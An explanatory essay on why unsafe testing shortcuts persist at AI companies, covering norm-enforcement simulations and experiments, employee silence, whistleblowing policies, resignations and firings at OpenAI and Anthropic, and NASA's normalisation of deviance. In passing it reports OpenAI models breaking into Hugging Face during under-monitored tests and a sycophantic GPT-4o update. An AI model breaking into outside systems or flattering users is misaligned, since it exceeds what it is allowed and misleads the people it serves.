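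Centola and colleagues propose that people enforce norms they reject to make their compliance look sincere. People who believe in a norm tend to distrust those who follow it only to be liked, since such followers will stop when nobody is watching. People who are pretending also tend to overestimate how easily others can see through them. Criticising a dissenter is an easy way for them to seem genuine, but it also gives everyone else a reason to pretend.

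### The rules of the Emperor's Dilemma

Centola and colleagues built a computer simulation to test whether enforcement of a norm could spread through a population that mostly dislikes it. Each simulated person either believes in the norm or opposes it, and has a strength of conviction between 0 and 1. Believers have a conviction of 1, so no amount of pressure sways them. Opponents have convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38.

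At each turn, a person looks at their neighbours, counts those who are pressing others to comply, subtracts those who are pressing others to defy the norm, and divides by the total number of neighbours. The result is the social pressure on that person. Three rules then apply:

1. An opponent complies if the pressure is greater than their conviction.
2. An opponent who complies also presses others to comply if the pressure is greater than their conviction plus 0.125. The 0.125 represents the extra cost of enforcing.
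3. A person who is acting on their real belief presses others to do the same if their conviction, multiplied by the share of neighbours who are acting against that belief, is greater than 0.125.

Conviction therefore works in two ways. A firm opponent is less likely to become a false enforcer and more likely to push back.

In the team of ten, the norm is that one week of testing is enough. Two people believe in it and eight oppose it, with convictions of 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.38. Everyone can see everyone else, and at every step each person decides again based on what the others did at the step before. In the simulation people start by acting on their real beliefs, so at first the eight opponents openly ask for four weeks. The two believers see them defying the norm and start to press them to comply.

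| Step | Pressure on opponents not yet enforcing | Opponents who now comply | Opponents who now press others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9, or 0.22 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/9, or 0.44 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8/9, or 0.89 | 8 | 8 |

At step 1, the pressure is enough to make the four mildest opponents comply, and the two mildest also start pressing others. That doubles the pressure, and by step 2 everyone complies. By step 3, all eight opponents are pressing one another to accept a plan they all reject. The two believers stop pressing once they see full compliance, and the practice would continue even if they left the company.

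The order of events can change this result. Suppose the team members decide one at a time instead, and the opponents with convictions of 0.14 and 0.19 go first. They comply but don't press anyone. The two firmest opponents go next, see four colleagues complying, and push back. Two people now press in each direction, so the pressure is zero, nobody else gives way, and the two opponents who complied can return to asking for four weeks. If the firm opponents then relax, the believers can try again. But if the firm opponents had waited until step 2 of the table, they would have given way themselves.

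### What a few believers can start

In most of their simulations, Centola and colleagues placed 1,000 people on a grid, fewer than 1 per cent of them believers. When everyone could see the whole population, no cascade started, because five believers among 1,000 people put almost no pressure on anybody, and even the mildest opponents ignored them. With that view, a cascade started only when believers made up nearly a third of the population.

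However, nearly everyone came to enforce the norm when people saw only their eight immediate neighbours and the believers stood next to one another. An opponent beside three believers faced a pressure of 3/8, enough to turn about two-thirds of opponents into false enforcers. They then pressured their own neighbours, who did the same to theirs. Five believers scattered at random usually failed to start this spread, because no opponent had enough of them as neighbours.

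A company can resemble either version. Two believers among 1,000 employees are a negligible minority if everyone can observe everyone else. But if both work on a team of ten that sees little of anyone else, they are a fifth of the people whose opinion matters there.

Some further results are less intuitive:

- Adding the same number of equally stubborn opponents, who always pressed their real view, did not stop the cascades. This differs from the team of ten, where two firm opponents held off two believers. The difference may be one of position, as a few stubborn people in a population of 1,000 are seldom standing where the pressure starts.
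- Replacing a share of local ties with ties to random people made cascades weaker. Above about 1 per cent they became smaller and rarer, and above 10 per cent they did not occur. People with random contacts had a more representative sample of the population, and the neighbourhoods overlapped less.
- When the researchers let some chance into people's decisions, cascades could begin with no believers at all.
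- When false enforcers slowly came to believe in the norm, the norm collapsed. New believers no longer had anything to prove, so they stopped pressing others, and opponents with stronger convictions were then free to defy it. In one run, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply.

The last result is easy to overgeneralize because it depends on the assumption that converts have weak convictions and don't much care what others do. In a company, a converted manager could write the norm into the launch plan, and the norm would then persist without peer pressure.

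This is a simulation, so it can show that a handful of believers could produce such an outcome under certain rules, but not that they ever have. The paper describes its model as highly specific and states that no known empirical study clearly favours real enforcement over imagined enforcement or simple herd behaviour. The simulated people also can't talk privately, which is probably how many such cascades end in real offices.

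One part of the model does apply to organisations where everyone can see how everyone else behaves. Once all of them enforce the norm, this visibility no longer helps, because people see only enforcement and anyone who deviates does so alone. Openness can therefore prevent an unpopular norm from forming but may not remove one that already exists.

### Wine, vinegar and a meaningless essay

Willer and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the simulation in three experiments.

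In the first, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each student saw the ratings of four supposed fellow tasters, who all praised A and, on average, rated B worse than C. The student then gave a public rating. After that, a fifth taster disagreed with the first four and rated A and B the same. A computer simulated all five of these tasters.

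Of the 51 students whose data was not lost in a computer crash, 27 rated B below A, as the group had. The students then graded one another's ability as tasters, half of them in private and half believing that the group would see their grades. Students who had gone along with the group graded the lone dissenter higher than the four conformists in private, but lower when they thought the group would see. Students who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both conditions.

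The strength of this design is its comparison of public and private grades. If the students had really come to believe that B was worse, they should have marked the dissenter down in private too. The measure of conformity is rougher. Eleven students went against the group and rated B above A even though the wines were identical, so some of the 27 probably preferred A by chance as well.

In a pilot with 18 students, simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine and gave the plain wine B low marks, but the students still rated B well above the vinegary wine. False enforcement may therefore require some uncertainty about who is right, at least when the penalty for dissent is as mild as a bad grade from strangers.

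The second experiment replaced the wine with part of an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. Willer and colleagues told 76 students that a distinguished Harvard philosopher had written it. Students who rated the essay in private gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. As with the wine, students who had praised the essay rated fellow admirers above a lone critic when those ratings were public. In private they rated the two about equally, a weaker result than in the wine experiment, where they had preferred the dissenter.

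The third experiment tested whether enforcing a view makes a person's support for it seem sincere. Forty-five students learned about a person who had publicly praised the same essay, and guessed how that person had rated it in an earlier confidential questionnaire. Some students were told that the person had given a critic of the essay a low score for competence, and they guessed a private rating of 7.73 out of 10. Students who were told that the person had scored the critic and an admirer equally guessed 6.31. The first group was also less suspicious that the person was pretending.

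So enforcement hides private disagreement, even when the disagreement is about an essay that makes no sense. As Kim and Zuckerman Sivan summarise this account in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, someone who enforces a norm looks more sincere than a bystander but is more likely to have departed from the norm in private. Loud support for a one-week evaluation would therefore be poor evidence for a manager trying to work out who actually supports it.

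These were small experiments on students who didn't know one another and had little at stake. The students lost nothing by enforcing the norm, and Willer and colleagues expect that they would have enforced it less if they had. They also suggest that the effect could be stronger in groups whose members depend on one another's approval, such as professional groups that demand sacrifices. A testing team differs from the students in both ways. Its members may well lose something by publicly mocking a colleague, which would make enforcement less likely, but their colleagues' approval also matters much more to them, which would make it more likely.

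### Could this happen in an AI company?

Staff at an AI company that has hired quickly may misjudge one another's views because many of them have not worked together for long, come from different fields and have few friends among their colleagues. Westphal and Bednar found that directors were most likely to misjudge one another under these conditions. Secrecy between projects adds to the problem. An evaluator who is not allowed to discuss a model outside her project hears from few colleagues, and if two of them are enthusiastic about speed, she will overestimate how common that enthusiasm is.

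Status matters as well. If a company celebrates people who ship models, employees can look committed by showing impatience with testing. OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety tests had begun, so everyone could tell what result was expected. An employee who then asked for another week of testing would have been asking to delay a launch the company had already arranged to celebrate.

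It is also often unclear how much testing is enough. The students in the pilot refused to praise obviously bad wine, and engineers would probably refuse just as firmly to launch an obviously dangerous model. But competent people could sincerely disagree about whether a week of testing is adequate, so an evaluator who doubts that it is can't be sure that her colleagues are only pretending to approve, or even that she is right.

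There are good reasons to doubt that staff at AI companies misjudge their colleagues' views or enforce practices they reject. These companies employ people to work on safety, and some of them voice their concerns loudly. Anthropic's head of alignment has said in public that development is becoming too fast, and sources have described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Willer and colleagues' second experiment, students who had refused to go along favoured the lone critic even more in public than in private, so visible dissenters may attract support as well as hostility. A team that argues about its test schedule every month is unlikely to have eight objectors who each think they are nearly alone.

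This helps more if the arguments cover specifics such as next month's evaluation. Even then, a large company chat channel may not reveal what colleagues think, because it shows only what they are willing to write under their own names.

Staff may instead judge their colleagues' views correctly, or even overestimate how many colleagues share their own. Psychologists have documented this kind of overestimation, which they call the false consensus effect. People who chose to test models for dangerous abilities might easily assume that everyone around them is as worried as they are. Pluralistic ignorance would not explain why they keep quiet.

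Companies also have managers, unlike the simulated population, and staff can obey a manager without misjudging their colleagues' views. Obedience fits some of the documented cases better than misjudgement does. Misjudgement can't account for the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, since testers voiced their doubts. The rushed tests of the original GPT-4o are harder to classify. The safety team may simply have obeyed, or each member may have thought the others were coping with the schedule. We would need to know whether they complained to one another that week to tell which explanation is right, and this is unclear from the published accounts.

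## Silence, unheeded warnings and departures

A shortcut can persist even when staff judge their colleagues' views correctly. Suppose Ana learns that seven of her nine colleagues share her objection to the one-week plan. She may still say nothing because she expects trouble, complain and get nowhere, or find another job. In each case, the plan stays in place.

A manager may hear little dissent in all three cases, but the causes need different remedies. Someone who has never raised a concern may need to know that doing so is safe, while someone who has already complained twice probably wants to see something change.

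### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Organisational silence occurs when many members of an organisation withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or risky. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the idea in *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper with no new data. They argue that many managers dislike criticism, and that some also believe that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers with these beliefs tend to keep decisions at the top, create few regular ways to report bad news, and react badly when someone reports it anyway. Employees tell each other about these reactions and come to believe that speaking up is futile or dangerous. New recruits can pick up this belief from colleagues without testing it themselves.

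Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85 per cent said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue with a boss although they thought it important. The interviewees could give more than one reason:

- 30 per cent feared that others would label them or think badly of them.
- 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship.
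- 25 per cent thought that speaking up would be futile.
- 22.5 per cent feared retaliation or punishment.

The 85 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost anyone who has worked for a few years can remember one such occasion. The sample was also small and did not come from AI companies. The reasons for staying silent are more informative. Fear of looking like a troublemaker ranked above fear of punishment, and a company can't do much to reduce the first fear by forbidding retaliation.

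People also follow unspoken rules about when it is acceptable to speak up. James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which combined interviews at a large technology company with surveys of other working adults. People assumed that a boss would take criticism of a process personally, that they needed solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up would hurt their careers. The surveys linked these beliefs to silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences. Because people bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, a team may stay quiet even when its manager is friendly.

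Expecting staff to have solid data before they speak up is a particular problem in safety testing, where evaluators who want more time usually want it because they don't have the data yet. Some testers spoke up without such data when they told OpenAI that its sycophantic update "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to their impressions.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question, without suffering for it. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback. In an earlier study of hospital units, she found that better-led units had higher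 recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A safety team that files no complaints could therefore be either content or afraid to speak.

### Contracts and reporting channels

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from acknowledging that it existed.

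Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Several whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

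These terms made it expensive to explain a resignation, though they did not stop anyone from objecting in a launch meeting. Staff who stayed were therefore less likely to learn that a colleague had left over safety. Without an explanation, they would know only that the colleague had left, and people change jobs for many reasons.

The large developers now have policies on raising concerns, but some are harder for outsiders to inspect than others. OpenAI publishes its policy, which prohibits retaliation, covers AI safety as well as misconduct, and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. Since April 2024 it has run an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, recorded that Anthropic and xAI had policies but had not made them public. Anthropic told the institute that its policy protects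 confidentiality and external reporting (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025), and it later prepared to publish the policy. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy, after similar steps by Anthropic.

Critics doubt that internal whistleblowing policies give employees much protection. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI, which campaigns for better policies at AI companies, adds that an internal policy rarely gives an employee rights that a court would enforce.

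AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. That doesn't follow from the figure, because most people report internally first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data showing that three-quarters of those who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had done so. If nine in ten reports are internal, nine in ten retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many people reported by each route and suffered no retaliation.

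AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but it gives no percentage.

### When a warning has no effect

An unsafe practice may continue even after someone overcomes all these obstacles and voices a concern. In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the clearest case from an AI company in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*.

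Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the syndicated text in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company dismissed them or acted too slowly.

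Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development while it strengthened security in research and testing.

The reporters saw the emails, which makes this better evidence than most anonymous complaints. It shows that top executives knew of the concern, so neither silence nor a misjudgement of what staff thought can explain the lack of monitoring. The executives reportedly replied about the release date and did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate. However, readers have only a summary of the emails, from a newspaper that is suing OpenAI over copyright. It is also unclear how many colleagues agreed with the two employees, or whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging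 Face.

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report that NDTV published in November 2026, cites five people who said that staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and now reviews these tools regularly.

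A leader's agreement with a warning can be as ineffective as a refusal. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and releasing new models less aggressively. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Altman said he agreed, but very little changed.

An ignored warning makes the next one less likely, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to email an executive about the one-week plan. She values getting the four weeks back at 12 points, and expects the email to cost her 5 points in time and goodwill. She should write if

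(probability that the email works) × 12 > 5.

Ana has never tried this before, so she treats every possible success rate as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. Her expected gain is 6 points, so she sends the email. The executive turns her down. Under her starting assumption, the estimated chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2), so her estimate is now 1/3. A second email has an expected gain of only 4 points, so she doesn't write it.

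Ana's estimate then stays at 1/3, because she has stopped collecting evidence. If a new executive would act on every warning, she won't find out. Colleagues who heard about her email can lower their own estimates without writing anything. The executives see fewer warnings and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

By the same arithmetic, Ana would write again if she heard that a colleague's warning had succeeded. She would then have seen one failure and one success, so her estimate would return to 1/2. She would also write if the stakes rose to 20 points, because a 1/3 chance would then be worth 6.7. Being ignored should therefore silence people with minor concerns first, while those who think the danger is grave keep writing. That may be why some OpenAI employees continued for months.

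Some warnings do work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns from its own researchers, according to DT Next. In August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face, so staff could reasonably conclude either that management now listens or that it listens only after something has gone badly wrong.

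An executive can also be right to reject a warning, since some warnings are mistaken and large companies receive more than they can act on. But an employee who gets no reasons can't tell whether someone considered a warning and rejected it or nobody read it. In both cases, she will think it less likely that future warnings will have an effect.

### How departures change who is left

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how members of a declining organisation can either leave or stay and complain. He noticed that leaving can weaken complaint, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, are often the first to go. Loyalty delays their departure and gives them a reason to try complaining first.

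Take a company with 100 employees, 60 of whom object to a practice. Thirty of the objectors leave. What happens to opinion depends on who replaces them:

| Replacements | Staff | Objectors | Share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 30 | 43 per cent |
| 30 people with the same mix of views as the original staff | 100 | 48 | 48 per cent |
| 30 supporters of the practice | 100 | 30 | 30 per cent |

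Objectors lose their majority in every row. In the last row, support rises from 40 per cent to 70 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. A manager who compared staff surveys from before and after the departures would probably think that people had come to support the practice. The practice would also no longer count as persisting without endorsement.

Open dissent can fall faster than private dissent. If 30 of the original 60 objectors left, including the only 20 who ever spoke in meetings, half the objectors would remain but no one would object in meetings. Each remaining objector would also have 29 allies instead of 59, too few for anyone willing to speak only if at least 40 others agreed.

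In the last row, every new recruit is assumed to support the practice, which is extreme. A milder version is plausible, because people who dislike a company's reputation for speed are less likely to apply. Safety researchers may also take jobs because they think the company needs more critics, which would have the opposite effect.

Staying at a company to oppose its practices also has risks. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues gave them the recognised role of in-house dissenter, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An AI company could treat a well-liked safety researcher similarly.

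A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more force. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to quit. But researchers can make this threat only while they still work there.

### Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 fits Hirschman's sequence of complaint, then exit. He had co-led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time", and his team was struggling to get computing power although OpenAI had promised the team 20 per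 cent of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

Transformer counted eight recent departures among people known for their concerns about safety, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* cites an estimate Kokotajlo gave Fortune that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August. He said those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

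If Kokotajlo's count is right, this small group lost nearly half its members, similar to the share of objectors who left the hypothetical company. But his count doesn't cover the replacements' views, and he did not know every leaver's reasons. Leike and another senior researcher, John Schulman, moved to Anthropic. So some of these departures moved concerned researchers from one rival to another, and opinion across the industry may have changed much less than opinion at OpenAI.

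### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years building models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear privately.

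Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence that the company took shortcuts, because Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that pressure to move fast could make teams skip steps.

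*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger still worked there, which shows that people who stay don't necessarily approve. Coxon left publicly, with a post that drew more than 115 million views. Unlike someone bound by OpenAI's old terms, he could tell his former colleagues why he had gone. Others have since done the same, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned with a critical essay.

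### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Some departures are involuntary. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's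 commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job, and that the company told him, without details, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni said he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety groups. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

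Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. On 1 September a news site published details of the technique behind OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of passing them on, and asked to see the three employees' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats had been set to disappear. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for firing them. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

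The public evidence does not settle whether the three researchers' advocacy contributed to OpenAI's decision to fire them. They had criticised the company in public for weeks and kept their jobs. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI could have acted sooner if it wanted to punish criticism, and most companies would investigate a leak of technical secrets. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also been arguing inside the company against the kind of model design that the leak concerned, and for giving outside evaluators more access.

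The researchers' letter to OpenAI is also evidence against a long-standing culture of silence. They wrote that until the firings they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Together with the ignored emails, this suggests that some OpenAI staff found it easier to voice concerns than to get them acted on. Korbak says colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey testing his claim.

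Still, the firings could make staff quieter even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees can see that three outspoken colleagues have gone but can't see the evidence against them. In Ana's original calculation, the expected gain from writing her email exceeded the expected loss by one point. Even if she believes OpenAI is almost certainly telling the truth, she might now think the email carries a 2 per cent risk of dismissal. If she values her job at 100 points, that risk adds 2 points to her expected loss, and she keeps quiet.

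OpenAI has told staff that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* observes that the company would say this whether or not it was true, and that employees will need evidence that is harder to produce than a statement before they believe it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, a cautious employee is likely to avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

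## How standards shift after releases that go well

Employees who keep quiet or resign in protest usually still think the practice is wrong. Others change their minds. They see a model released after a shortened test, nothing bad happens, and the next shortened test bothers them less. When this happens across an organisation, it is called normalisation of deviance.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with seals it knew to be flawed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book on the launch with popularising the term. The best evidence still comes from NASA and other industries with long accident records. The evidence on AI companies is mostly their published rules, disputes over how those rules were applied, and testimony from former staff.

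### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn was a fault by the original standard.

| Date | What engineers learned | What happened next |
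|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed, which loosened the seal | Thiokol doubted that this mattered. A NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but NASA did not order a redesign |
| 1980 | Nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum | NASA still listed the joint as having a backup |
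| November 1981 | On the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | New tests convinced managers that the second ring was not a dependable backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup and kept flying |
| 1985 | A second ring in a nozzle joint was damaged, which meant that the first had failed | NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches |

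AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014) quotes the commission's finding that Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who imposed constraints on the boosters like the one in 1985, also "regularly waived" them. As the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this failed to alarm people who understood the engineering. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the damage had occurred in such unusual circumstances that it seemed unlikely to happen again. Others became routine, occurring so often that they looked like normal behaviour for the machine. Nearly every mission produced anomalies in many parts, so a burned ring didn't stand out.

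NASA's engineers also kept making repairs, using heat-resistant putty to protect the rings. The shuttle kept returning safely, which suggested that the repairs worked.

The team used each decision as the starting point for the next. Suppose each of the ten members will accept a test period up to one week shorter than normal. If "normal" means the original four weeks, they will accept three weeks but refuse two. If it means the length of the last test period, they will accept three weeks, then two, then one, without ever agreeing to cut more than a week at a time.

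The burden of proof moved too. Barkett and colleagues write that NASA once had to show that a flight was safe, but that people urging caution eventually had to prove it was unsafe. This change matters most when there is little data. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold but, according to Columbia Magazine, had too little data to persuade NASA's managers. The lack of data would have stopped the launch under the old rule, but under the new one it let the launch go ahead. An AI evaluator is in much the same position when she asks for three more weeks because she doesn't yet know what a model can do.

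### Did managers knowingly gamble?

According to Psych Safety, the commission and the press had settled on an account in which managers gambled, knowing the seals might kill the crew but flying anyway to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the centre that managed the boosters, puts the commission's finding more cautiously, saying that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

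Vaughan disagrees with the gambling account. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Her best evidence is that NASA always halted flights to fix other faults that were clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Managers willing to risk lives to stay on schedule would presumably have flown with the cracked duct. NASA also moved or retired the managers responsible, yet standards slipped in a similar way before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

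Some facts fit Vaughan's account less well. The commission found that NASA played down the joint problems in briefings to management. A January 1978 memo warned of "catastrophic failure", and the engineers who wrote a second memo a year later had received no reply to the first. This does not prove that managers knowingly gambled, because a manager can know about a hazard and sincerely believe it is under control. But it suggests that some people at NASA did not do enough to check whether their belief was true.

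The two accounts imply different remedies. A larger penalty may deter a manager who is knowingly trading safety for speed, but it won't do much to deter one who thinks the practice is safe and so doesn't expect to incur the penalty.

### When objectors come round

Normalisation is a borderline case of an unsafe practice persisting without endorsement, because people gradually come to endorse the practice. In 1979, NASA engineers called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". By 1986, the people authorising launches believed that flying with eroded seals was normal.

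The same could happen in the team of ten. Suppose two of the eight objectors stop objecting after each launch that goes well. Six people still object after the first launch, but only four do after the second, so the objectors are no longer a majority.

Ana, one of the remaining four, at first believed that only three of her colleagues agreed with her. More of them did at the time, but her estimate has since become correct. A secret ballot at the first launch would have embarrassed the manager. After the second launch, a ballot would go six to four in favour of the one-week plan and probably strengthen it.

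### How much a clean record proves

People can usually learn very little from launches without a disaster, so those who changed their minds because of them probably didn't have good reason to.

Suppose a company has made 20 comparable releases without a disaster. If each had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^20. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

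1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

If every release carried a 14 per cent chance of disaster, about one company in 20 would still get through 20 releases without one. The true rate could be far lower, but that can't be established from the record alone. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent per flight. A company would need 299 releases without a disaster to bring the bound down to 1 per cent.

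The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk. If each model were a tenth more likely to cause a disaster than the one before, the upper bound for the twentieth would be about 29 per cent. If better safeguards made each model a tenth less likely to cause a disaster than the one before, the bound would be about 4 per cent. People who disagree about whether AI models are becoming more dangerous should therefore draw different conclusions from the same record.

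Google's release of an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 shows how confidence in one model's safety can carry over to a stronger model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, as its rules seemed to require. A spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google did run those tests, it had more evidence than Gemini 3 Pro's record, but outsiders couldn't check them.

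A clean record is even weaker evidence of whether a particular test is worth keeping. Suppose the tests that Ana's team dropped would catch a serious fault in one release out of 20. Without them, the chance that four launches in a row go well is still 0.95^4, or 81 per cent. Someone who initially thought the tests were equally likely to be this useful or useless should still think, after the four launches, that there is a 45 per cent chance they are useful.

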